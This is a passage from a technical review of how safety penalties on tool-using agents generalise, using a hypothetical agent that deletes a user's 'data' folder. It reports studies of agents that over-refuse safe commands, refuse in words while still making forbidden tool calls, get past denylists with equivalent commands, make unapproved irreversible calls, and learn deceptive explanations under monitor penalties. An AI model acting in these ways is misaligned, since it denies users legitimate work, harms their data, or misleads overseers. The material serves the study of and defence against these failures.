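where $\mu$ is the change common to all prompts and words, $A_p$ depends on the prompt, $B_w$ depends on the word, and $I_{pw}$ is whatever remains for that combination.

In Qwen3.5-4B, the common part made up 30% of the total (measured by squared size), twice as much as the part that depended on the word. Very different words therefore pushed the model in much the same direction. On prompts and words left out of the calculation, the size of that push predicted the change in refusal fairly well (correlation 0.65). Adding the common change directly to a model's internal state, with no alarming word in the prompt, increased refusals in all eight models.

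This complicates the theory's hopeful case, in which a penalty spreads to other spellings through a shared internal feature. These models have such a feature, but it responds partly to vocabulary. A penalty on `rm -r data` that spread through a feature like this could make other alarming-looking commands rarer without reducing destructive ones that look ordinary.

Adding one unrelated alarming word to the end of a request raised refusal by 10 to 49 points, depending on the model. The requests were harmful ones that the models had answered at least some of the time, so many of the extra refusals were arguably correct, even though an unrelated word had triggered them. Harmless requests give cleaner evidence. The researchers added ten of the words that most increased refusal in Qwen3.5-4B, mostly sexual or abusive terms, to 20 harmless prompts that the model almost never refused. Refusal was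 37 points higher than with neutral words. In nearly all of these refusals, the model treated the added word as part of the request, so it may have misread what the user wanted.

A replacement test avoids that problem because the request stays natural. Zhang and colleagues took harmless requests that a model had refused and swapped one word for a synonym with no harmful associations. The refusal rate fell by 3 to 28 points across the eight models, while swapping an inert word changed it by at most 2 points.

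Some of the synonyms changed the meaning, though. An independent language model judged that only 61% of the edited requests still asked for the same thing. Among those, the drop was 2 to 16 points, compared with 1 to 4 for inert words. Wording does have an effect of its own, but it is smaller than the headline figure.

Most refusals also persisted after the replacement. In a second version of the test, Qwen3.5-4B refused 93% of the harmless requests before the replacement and 65% afterwards. Other words may have triggered the remaining refusals, but the models also respond to context. When safe and unsafe requests shared "kill" as their most alarming word, the same internal signal still distinguished them in at least 94% of comparisons.

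It is hard to guess which words a model is sensitive to. The researchers picked 24 words that they expected to be reassuring, including educational and professional ones. No group of these words clearly lowered refusal, and words about containment raised it. The researchers didn't track the sensitivity through training, so it could come from the original training text, safety training, or both.

### Refusing safe uses of a dangerous string

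An evasive model does the harm with a command that nobody penalised. A model averse to a string makes the opposite error by refusing even safe uses of that string. If Ana asks it to clear out old build files, it won't run `rm -r build` because the command looks like the one that destroyed the customer records. The same model can make both errors, refusing `rm -r build` and then running `shutil.rmtree("data")`.

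*BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools, separately labels agents that refuse a legitimate, safe action without a valid reason. Such refusals often matter in ordinary computer work. One task in *OSGuard* (2026) requires the agent to end a frozen word-processor program while leaving an unrelated program and other open work alone. The agent fails if it ends no programs or ends them all. Another task requires the agent to change the permissions on 11 files without changing those of a protected folder.

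*SCOUT* (2026), a paper on the safety of agents that operate computers, applies a similar standard to deletion. Its guidelines class an `rm` as unsafe when it reaches too far across shared or system folders, or when a clean-up removes the user's originals, rather than whenever the command appears.

A developer who counts only disasters won't notice this error. Similarly, counting only forbidden calls would not have shown that Yu's agent had stopped creating permitted calendar events.

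### Refusing in words and acting anyway

Safety training has mostly taught models to write refusals like "I can't help with that", but a refusal is also a string, and an agent can write it and still make the tool call. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) measured how often this happens. They gave six leading models of early 2026 simulated tools in six fields, including medicine, finance and computer infrastructure. In each field, seven scenarios contained a forbidden request, usually with a manipulative story attached, and two contained a permitted one.

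Each scenario ran with a neutral system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), with one that stressed safety, and with one that encouraged tool use. Including repeats and other variations, this produced 17,420 scored runs. A program checked every attempted call against fixed rules. The main measure for a run $x$ is

$$\text{GAP}(x)=\text{T-safe}(x)\wedge\neg\,\text{TC-safe}(x)$$

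A run is T-safe if the model's final message refuses and contains no protected personal data. It is TC-safe if the model attempted no forbidden call. GAP identifies runs where the model refused in words but still attempted a forbidden call. A low GAP rate doesn't necessarily mean the model is safe, because a model that never refuses has a rate of zero.

The safety prompt reduced forbidden calls in all six models, but 219 runs, about 5% of those with that prompt, still combined a refusal with a forbidden call. The worst case was GPT-5.2 with the prompt that encouraged tool use. It refused in 266 runs and attempted a forbidden call in 211 of them. In some runs the caution appeared only in its written answer, which replaced sensitive details with "[REDACTED]" while the arguments of its tool calls contained the real values.

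These are the results for forbidden requests with the neutral prompt:

| Model | Refused in words but attempted a forbidden call | Made no tool call | No forbidden call, all runs | No forbidden call, runs with at least one call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2% | 74% | 80% | 24% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 22% | 31% | 11% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4% | 21% | 33% | 15% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4% | 7% | 21% | 14% |
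| Kimi K2.5 | 8% | 19% | 30% | 14% |
| GLM-4.7 | 7% | 14% | 23% | 11% |

Claude looks far safer than the others across all runs, but much of its lead disappears in the last column, which omits runs without a tool call. Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that Claude's advantage is mainly that it avoids tools. This is probably too harsh, because in four of the six fields any call to a tool that reads data counted as forbidden. Making no call was therefore often the right answer, and the last column leaves those successes out. The column does show that models that made a call seldom limited themselves to permitted ones, so their caution worked mostly by stopping tool use altogether.

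The program scored the refusal in the final message, after all the calls, so a model may have looked something up, seen that the data was private, and declined to pass it on. Declining at that point would partly excuse a lookup, but not `rm -r data`, because the records are already deleted when the model writes its final message.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, ran a similar test on five open-weight models and looked only at harmful requests that each model had refused in chat. With tools available, 10% to 52% of these requests led to an unsafe call. The tool versions of the prompts also named specific tools, so some of the difference may come from the wording.

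In four of the five models, an internal signal associated with refusal was weaker when tools were present. Restoring it to its chat level prevented some unsafe calls, but mostly because the model then called no tool. *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) links a similar weakening to the structured format of agents' tool descriptions. Its remedy is to have the model judge the request with the same descriptions written as plain text, which suggests that caution can depend on how information is formatted as well as on what it means.

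### Whether training in text reaches the tool call

Cartagena and Teixeira suggest that partly separate internal processes produce a model's words and its tool calls, and that safety training mainly affects the words. If so, training a model to refuse in plain text might leave its tool calls unchanged. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, tested this on seven open-weight models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. The models had one tool, which fetched web pages. Each of 296 harmful requests came with the address of a relevant page, and the researchers recorded whether the model fetched it. Before any further training, the models also wrote a refusal in the same turn as 33.6% of the harmful calls.

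The team then fine-tuned each model on 80 harmful requests with short written refusals and 80 harmless instructions with ordinary answers. The training data contained no tool calls and none of the test requests.

| Model | Page fetched for harmful requests, before | After | Page fetched for harmless requests, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.3% | 50.7% | 99.0% |
| Hermes-3-8B | 84.5% | 29.7% | 94.9% |
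| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 89.9% | 28.4% | 95.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64.2% | 28.0% | 80.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.6% | 99.0% | 100.0% |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 44.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 7.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

In the first three models, training on text alone changed the decision to call the tool, and the models still served harmless requests. Llama-3.2-3B also made fewer harmful calls but lost some harmless ones. The other three runs failed. Granite and Mistral-7B stopped using the tool, and Qwen produced repeated tool-call tokens. Because each model was trained only once, these results are evidence that training on text can carry over to tool calls, but they don't show that it usually does.

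The three good results are evidence against the narrowest kind of string learning, since a refusal sentence and a tool call share almost no tokens. Competition for probability could still explain part of the effect, because making a refusal the likely opening of a reply makes a tool call less likely at the same position. But the models also had to recognise harmful requests that they hadn't seen in training, so they can't have relied only on memorised prompts. The evidence is indirect for a token-level penalty, because this training rewarded good refusals without penalising anything.

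The same study has some evidence that the models respond to what the user wants done. The researchers rewrote 147 of the requests, replacing the harmful topic or the requested operation with something neutral. Neutralising the operation increased tool calls by 19 points on average, compared with 8 for neutralising the topic. When the requests kept the harmful topic but asked for something protective or educational, six of the seven models fetched the page at least 99.7% of the time.

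An alarming topic was therefore not enough to stop these models. This seems to conflict with the word-trigger results, but the two studies measured different things. Zhang and colleagues counted written refusals, often on requests chosen because a model had refused them, while Nawal and colleagues counted calls to a read-only tool. The rewritten requests differed in both wording and meaning, so the 19 points can't be attributed to meaning alone.

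Avoiding the tool didn't always prevent harmful responses, either. Before the extra training, Mistral-7B fetched the page for only 7.8% of harmful requests, the lowest share of the seven models, so it would have ranked as the safest by tool calls alone. But it answered many of the other requests from memory, and 67.2% of all its responses were harmful.

### Workarounds at run time

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts unintended actions by its model Claude into four categories, two of which involve working around a restriction or limit. A workaround looks much like string aversion, because the agent avoids one route and takes another, but it has a different cause. A restriction changes the model's input, the context $x$ in $p_\theta(s\mid x)$, while a training penalty changes the weights $\theta$.

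Suppose Ana's disk is full and a denylist blocks `rm -r data`. The agent reads the error message, still needs the space, and tries Python. It would have no reason to switch if the command weren't blocked, and might have no reason to delete anything if the disk had more free space. An agent with string aversion could write the Python line on its first attempt, even on a machine that blocks nothing, because training has made that line more likely. The log would then contain no failed command to alert the developer.

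*Just Do It!?* (2025) found that computer-using agents often considered how to take the next step rather than whether to take it. Some noted a risk but went ahead because the user had asked. Cartagena and Teixeira report a preliminary observation that some models stop after a blocked call while others try alternative tools.

A workaround in a finished model isn't evidence that a penalty taught it to substitute one command for another, although a penalty can combine with another cause to produce the workaround.

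## Tests and training signals that target the effect

Nobody has yet tested what a penalty on `rm -r data` teaches an agent, but the tools to do so are available. A developer would penalise only that spelling of the command, let the agent work in disposable copies of a computer, and check which files are left.

### Penalise one spelling and inspect the disk

Every test run should start from an identical copy of Ana's files. *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation* (2026) describes a lightweight way to do this on Linux. The agent's commands can write only inside one working directory, they have no network connection, and a supervising process ends them when time runs out. The sandbox also rejects commands that match a recursive-deletion pattern. This experiment would have to leave that filter out, because it would block the familiar spellings and let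 through any substitute that didn't match the pattern. With the filter in place, even an untrained model might look averse to the string.

The test needs four groups of commands:

| Group | Example | If the model avoids the string | If it avoids the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalised spelling | `rm -r data` | Rare | Rare |
| Held-out spelling, same tool | `rm --recursive ./data` | As likely or likelier | Rare |
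| Other tool, same effect | `shutil.rmtree("data")` | As likely or likelier | Rare |
| Safe command containing the string | `grep "rm -r data" deploy.sh` (search a script for that text) | Possibly rarer | Little changed |

The developer can fill in the results in two ways. One is to give the model a fixed context and calculate the probability of each listed command, which works even for very unlikely commands. The other is to let the agent run freely and compare the disk before and after. This needs many more runs, but it catches deletions by commands that nobody thought to list.

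As in EffectWorld, a control model should train on the same good examples for the same number of steps, but without the penalty. Otherwise a drop in deletions could come from the good examples. Some tasks should also reward the harmful shortcut, for instance by filling the disk so that the build can finish only if something large is removed. If substitutes appear only in those tasks, the agent is probably trying to free space. If they also appear when the disk has plenty of room, the penalty is a more likely cause.

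Checking only the final state can miss damage done earlier in the run. *Learning What to Change* (2026), which trains educational agents, records the workspace before the run, after every tool call and at the end, so it catches changes that the agent later overwrites. The comparison must also cover file contents. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) tested the automatic checkers of two agent benchmarks by replaying runs with side effects planted in them. Its independent check for AppWorld counted the database rows each run wrote but didn't compare their values, which left 33 passing runs unresolved.

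### How much probability comes back

The main measure is the share of the penalised spelling's lost probability that reappears on its equivalents. Let $a$ be the penalised spelling and $B$ the set of equivalents, with $\pi_0$ for probabilities in the control model and $\pi_1$ for those in the penalised model:

$$R=\frac{\sum_{b\in B}\bigl(\pi_1(b)-\pi_0(b)\bigr)}{\pi_0(a)-\pi_1(a)}$$

In the invented `rm` example, removing `-rf` and rescaling the rest takes 0.60 away from the penalised spelling. `-r` gains 0.30 and `-fr` gains 0.075, so the equivalents recover 0.375 of the 0.60, and $R$ is 62.5%. $R$ is about 73% after the single penalty step with $k=2$, and about 118% after many tiny steps, when the probability of `-rf` has fallen to 0.001.

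When $R$ is 100%, the total probability of the harmful effect hasn't changed, and above that the penalty has made the harm more likely. Zero isn't a success either, because the equivalents are as likely as before. Action avoidance requires a negative value, but how negative $R$ can get depends on the starting probabilities. In this example the equivalents start with a combined probability of only 0.25, so if `-rf` loses all of its 0.60, $R$ can't fall below −42%. Anyone reporting $R$ should also publish the raw probabilities.

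*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) similarly adds up the probabilities of a forbidden word's variants, with and without an instruction not to use the word. Equivalents need counting because, in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025), NPO training to forget certain text made exact matches rare but left probability on likely paraphrases. This is close to string aversion, and NPO is one of the losses a developer might use on Ana's agent, though the outputs in the paper were answers rather than commands.

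$R$ also needs to be calculated separately for flags, paths, other tools and so on, because an average over all families of commands could hide differences between them. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026) found such a difference between phrasings of the same questions. It measured how often the correct answer had a higher likelihood than its rivals. After unlearning, this rate rose from 54.5% to 58.8% for one type of phrasing and fell from 53.0% to 45.7% for another, so the same training had suppressed the answer more under the second phrasing.

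### How many runs a rare deletion needs

Suppose the penalised agent completes 300 independent runs without deleting `data`. If the true deletion rate is $p$, the chance of this is $(1-p)^{300}$, which equals 5% when $p$ is about 1%. The 95% upper confidence bound on the deletion rate is therefore about 1%, which could still mean 100 lost folders in 10,000 similar jobs. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean runs.

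To compare two models, a developer needs roughly 2,300 runs of each for an 80% chance of distinguishing a 2% deletion rate from a 1% rate at the usual 5% significance level. Running ten tasks thirty times each doesn't count as 300 independent runs, because the agent may behave similarly each time it gets the same task.

Giving both models the same tasks makes them easier to compare. Kovalenko and Redchych pair the results by task and resample them 2,000 times to estimate the uncertainty. Their intervals account for variation from the choice of tasks but not between training runs, and a second NPO run with a different random seed more than tripled the number of unapproved calls in their shop. A convincing test would therefore need several trained models per condition. Nobody has run one, possibly in part because of the extra training required.

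### Penalising a list of spellings together

The most direct remedy is to put the known equivalents into one loss. For a list $A$ of complete commands, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_A=-\log\Bigl(1-\sum_{s\in A}\pi(s)\Bigr)$$

*A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (2017) defines a loss as the negative logarithm of the total probability of all outputs that satisfy a rule. Here the rule is that the agent writes none of the listed commands. When the list has only one command, this is unlikelihood loss applied to the whole command.

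At a single position, a small step lowers the logit of every listed token and raises all the others. With `-rf`, `-r` and `-fr` on the list in the `rm` example, the first small step reduces the total probability of recursive deletion more than twice as much as three separate unlikelihood penalties would. The probability of `-r` still rises at first, because `-rf` is falling faster, but moving probability between listed spellings no longer reduces the loss.

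If the developer forgets `-fr`, removing the other two spellings and rescaling raises its probability from 0.05 to 0.25. This is the main weakness of the method, and the gaps that Chen and Lin found in real denylists suggest that developers commonly forget spellings.

Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck (2023), in *A Pseudo-Semantic Loss for Autoregressive Models with Logical Constraints*, tried a loss of this kind on a list of slurs and swear words. They added it to a method that fine-tunes GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on its own non-toxic writing. Calculating the exact probability that a listed word appears anywhere in a text is impractical, so they sampled a text from the model and estimated the probability from small changes to that sample. The exact calculation is much easier for a few dozen complete commands at a fixed point in the text, because the model can score each one directly.

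For prompts that were already toxic, the table gives the share that produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts:

| Method | Toxic at least once |
|---|---|
| GPT-2, unchanged | 67.3% |
| GPT-2 with the listed words blocked at run time | 57.9% |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic writing | 35.7% |
| Fine-tuned, listed words blocked at run time | 27.1% |
| Fine-tuned with the list loss, nothing blocked | 20.1% |

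A separate classifier that wasn't limited to the listed words judged toxicity. If the list loss had removed only those words, it should have reduced toxicity about as much as blocking them did, but it reduced toxicity more. So training on the list probably also reduced some toxic text that contained none of the listed words. The model was very small and the classifier was imperfect, but the result is a reason for optimism about generalisation.

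### Normal forms and varied spellings

A program can identify some equivalent commands by converting each command to a *normal form*. It replaces aliases, puts flags in a standard order and works out the full path. In `/home/ana/shop`, both `rm -r data` and `rm --recursive ./data` become "`rm`, recursive, `/home/ana/shop/data`". During training, the penalty applies to any command the agent writes that has this normal form.

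Converting commands to a normal form before penalizing them should handle most flags, paths and aliases. Nobody appears to have tested this as a training penalty on shell commands, and the nearest precedent, stem lists in translation, didn't make the forbidden words rarer overall. A Python call has a different normal form from the equivalent shell command, and a script may not assemble a path until it runs, so a program that only reads the text may miss it.

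A normal form based on effects would cover more cases. In EffectWorld, the tool that updates a calendar event declares that it reads and changes the record with that event's number, so software can match calls by the record they affect. Shell commands carry no such declarations, but a sandbox can log the file operations that a program requests from the operating system. When `rm` and `shutil.rmtree` remove the same files, the log shows those removals for both, so software can match the calls even though their text differs.

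The developer can also vary surface details, such as tool names, during training, hoping the model learns what stays the same. Renaming tools in EffectWorld helped only a little, but it covered just a third of the office examples. Kovalenko and Redchych cite Hammer, an earlier function-calling model whose developers hid function names during training because models relied too much on naming conventions.

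The examples for Ana's agent would have to vary the command while keeping the lost folder the same. They would also need to include harmless uses of the same commands, or the model could learn that `rm` is always bad. The developer should keep whole families of deletion methods out of training, because training on every known way to delete a folder would leave none for testing generalisation.

### Penalising the decision to act

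The penalty can also start earlier, when the agent chooses between calling a tool and writing to the user. Every harmful call is still possible at that point, so a single penalty can in principle affect them all, whichever program they use.

Sha, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning*, found that penalising the marker that opens a tool call can also lead a model to avoid the string without avoiding the action. They trained agents to refuse malicious requests by penalising any response that contained the marker, but the models could still try to call the tools without it. The paper gives no count, though this appears to be the closest thing to string aversion reported from an agent's safety training.

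Leaving out the marker may be harmless if the surrounding software then ignores the call, but some software still accepts it. EffectWorld's parser, for example, also accepts calls written as code or as plain structured data without the marker.

Sha and colleagues responded by training a classifier to recognise refusals, and rewarded the model only if it both wrote no marker and clearly refused. The full reward required the agent to carry out harmless requests directly, refuse malicious ones, and ask the user before doing anything sensitive. A simulated user answered yes or no at random, and the agent had to obey. In one example, an administrator asks the trained agent to remove a folder of temporary files, and the agent asks for approval before deleting it.

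These are the scores for the version trained on threats from users. Higher is better in every row:

| Test | 7B model before | After | 14B model before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent SafetyBench (public safety test) | 15.3 | 69.9 | 31.9 | 88.8 |
| Own malicious requests | 0.9 | 99.2 | 5.6 | 97.3 |
| Own sensitive requests | 0.0 | 98.9 | 0.0 | 99.7 |
| Own harmless requests | 56.0 | 97.0 | 75.0 | 92.5 |
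| Berkeley leaderboard (public tool-use test) | 95.3 | 84.3 | 95.5 | 68.5 |
| Berkeley leaderboard, requests from real users | 75.2 | 54.7 | 74.8 | 32.2 |

The last two rows, especially for the larger model, are hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that safety improved without much loss of usefulness. The near-perfect scores come from the team's own tests. On the public tests, safety improved less and ordinary tool use dropped substantially. None of the tests checked whether an agent that had learned to refuse a harmful call would make the same change through a different call.

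A penalty on the decision to act works best if the model can predict what the action will do. *SafeMCP* (2026) trains this ability directly by basing part of the model's reward on whether it correctly judges the safety of the state immediately after an action. The model also has to remove unsafe tools from the agent's options and loses reward for removing safe ones, which discourages the blanket caution that affected Sha and colleagues' agents.

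### Training the agent to ask first

Unlike a penalty, a good example specifies what the agent should do instead. In EffectWorld, changing the good examples affected behaviour more than adding penalties did, but often in only one of the places where it was needed.

Kovalenko and Redchych retrained their model with two kinds of examples in which the right response was to decline. In one kind, they had removed the tool the request needed. In the other, the agent had tools related to the request, but none that could fulfill it.

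| Measure | Usual examples | Needed tool missing | Available tools don't fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success when asked to reply to someone who never wrote | 19.1% | 57.5% | 51.1% |
| Correctly calling nothing when no function fits | 75.0% | 75.0% | 89.6% |
| Unapproved irreversible calls in the shop | 24 | 42 | 64 |

Both sets of examples made the agent much better at noticing that the sender didn't exist. But in the unfamiliar shop it paid, cancelled and refunded without permission more often. The model had learned to decline in situations like the examples, but it hadn't become more careful about irreversible actions in general. With the missing-tool examples, another small model, Falcon3-3B, went from 6.2 calls per shop task to almost none.

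Examples that teach Ana's agent to ask should therefore include several commands with the same effect, and harmless clean-ups that the agent does without asking.

In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) trained LLM agents on complete runs that varied in how carefully the agent behaved. The tasks came from ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which one language model simulates the tools and another scores each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. In one task, much like Ana's problem, the user's disk is almost full and the agent must free as much space as possible without deleting important files.

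Plaut collected runs from 27 models and used DPO to train four models, of 7 to 14 billion parameters, on pairs of runs whose scores differed by at least 2 points. Half of the tasks were for training and half for testing. A different model scored the tests so that the agents couldn't succeed just by matching one judge's preferences.

Before safety training, the models usually acted at the first opportunity. When a user asked for "a larger dosage" of a patient's medicine, one of them guessed the new dose and entered it. After safety training, the same model asked what the dose should be. Further training for helpfulness left 84% of the safety gain in place, measured against models trained only for helpfulness.

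Safer models were less helpful. Across all the training set-ups, changes in helpfulness explained 77% of the variation in changes in safety ($R^2=0.77$; this $R$ is the ordinary correlation, not the measure defined above). Training for both goals at once produced a result on the same trend line, even though the data included runs that scored well on both. The judge scored safety by the likely harm, so a model shouldn't have scored well by switching to another harmful command. But Plaut tested new tasks rather than held-out spellings of commands, so the experiment can't show how far avoidance of one command extended to its equivalents.

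### Rewards computed from the resulting state

Reinforcement learning can base its reward on the state of the computer. If `data` disappears, the agent loses reward, whether it used `rm`, Python or a series of harmless-looking steps. If training makes a new way of deleting `data` more common, the agent will lose reward for that too when it appears in training runs, so nobody has to list it.

Fei, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *StateForge*, compare the changes an agent made with the changes its task required. Their reward is

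$$R_{\text{goal}}=\frac{|\mathcal{P}_{\text{match}}|}{|\mathcal{P}_x|+U}$$

where $\mathcal{P}_x$ is the set of required changes, $\mathcal{P}_{\text{match}}$ contains those the agent made correctly, and $U$ is the size of all unrequested changes. When an agent deletes or adds a whole group of records, $U$ counts every item in it. The training reward is 90% this score and 10% a check on format.

Suppose Ana's task requires one change, the removal of `build`. An agent that makes only that change scores 1. An agent that also deletes `data`, which holds 500 records, scores $1/501$, or about 0.002. An agent that does nothing scores 0, so deleting the records along with `build` earns slightly more than doing nothing, even though Ana would prefer that the agent do nothing. A developer who uses this reward for safety should add a negative term for serious damage.

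Training with this reward raised average success on τ²-Bench, a test of customer-service agents, from 85.3% to 91.2% for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 90.6% to 91.7% for the 9-billion-parameter model. These figures measure how often the agents completed their tasks. The paper doesn't test whether the agents avoided unseen spellings of a harmful command, and it notes that a matching state doesn't prove an action was safe or authorised.

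In robotics, *OopsieVerse* (2026) targets harm more directly by simulating damage to objects and using it as a penalty. A robot policy trained from scratch with this penalty placed a plate safely more than 80% of the time, compared with almost never when the reward covered only the task. The experiment shows that measured damage can be a usable training signal, although a robot arm doesn't choose between spellings of a command as a language model does.

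Rewards based on the final state can fail to penalize an agent that doesn't ask first when it should. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) reports that a retail agent learned to skip confirmation when its reward checked only the final database. If the customer would have said yes, the database looks the same whether or not the agent asked. These rewards can also miss an agent that reads private files, or deletes a folder and puts it back, because the disk ends up unchanged.

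*EnvFactory* (2026) compares final states and also scores how closely the calls match a reference run. The combined reward can credit steps that don't change the database, but it also depends on the form of the calls again. For Ana, it would be better to add a separate check that the user approved the deletion, since that check needn't depend on the command.

Developers can also change the training tasks so that the shortcut no longer earns reward. *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (2026) compared this with penalties from a monitor that reads the agent's output, in 20 training runs of a 4-billion-parameter model. The penalties either favoured deceptive explanations or punished valid solutions, while repairing the tests preserved honest reasoning and coding ability. If Ana's agent deletes records because the disk is full, giving the training machine a sensible way to free space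 may work better than punishing each deletion.

### The case for keeping token-level penalties

State-based training needs a working environment for every task and many runs in each, while a token-level penalty needs only a conversation and a bad command. Each of EffectWorld's penalty runs took between 2.5 and 4 hours on a single graphics processor, which makes it practical to correct a mistake soon after finding it.

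Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi (2024), in *Towards Minimal Targeted Updates of Language Models with Targeted Negative Training*, describe a very precise penalty that specifies where the lost probability should go. At a flagged token, the target is the original model's distribution with that token removed and the rest rescaled. Everywhere else, the target is the original model's unchanged distribution.

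The new method was tested on T5, a model with 220 million parameters that wrote replies to online comments. About 8.2% of the original model's replies were toxic. Unlikelihood combined with ordinary training on the acceptable tokens reduced this to 1.7%, but left 1,122 stray pairs of question marks in the replies. The best version of the new method reduced toxicity to 1.0% and left only three. Its replies also stayed much closer to the original model's, with a BLEU score of 60 rather than 37. In a larger model with a billion parameters, it was hard to reduce invented facts in summaries by more than 50% with this method.

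For `-rf`, however, this target is the same as the filter in the worked example, so perfect training would give $R=62.5\%$. Zhang and colleagues warn that similar bad words may become more common if nobody has flagged them. The method is much better suited to cases where the likely replacement is good, such as when `build` is the next most likely folder after `data`. Ana may then need only a small correction at that token, and a broad lesson about deletion could make the agent worse at its job.

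The method's target also doesn't depend on the order in which the developer flags tokens, so new ones can be added as they turn up. A developer could penalise `-rf`, run the agent in the sandbox, find through the disk check that it now uses `-r`, and flag that too. Testing on a family of commands kept out of training shows whether the model is learning anything beyond the list of flagged tokens.
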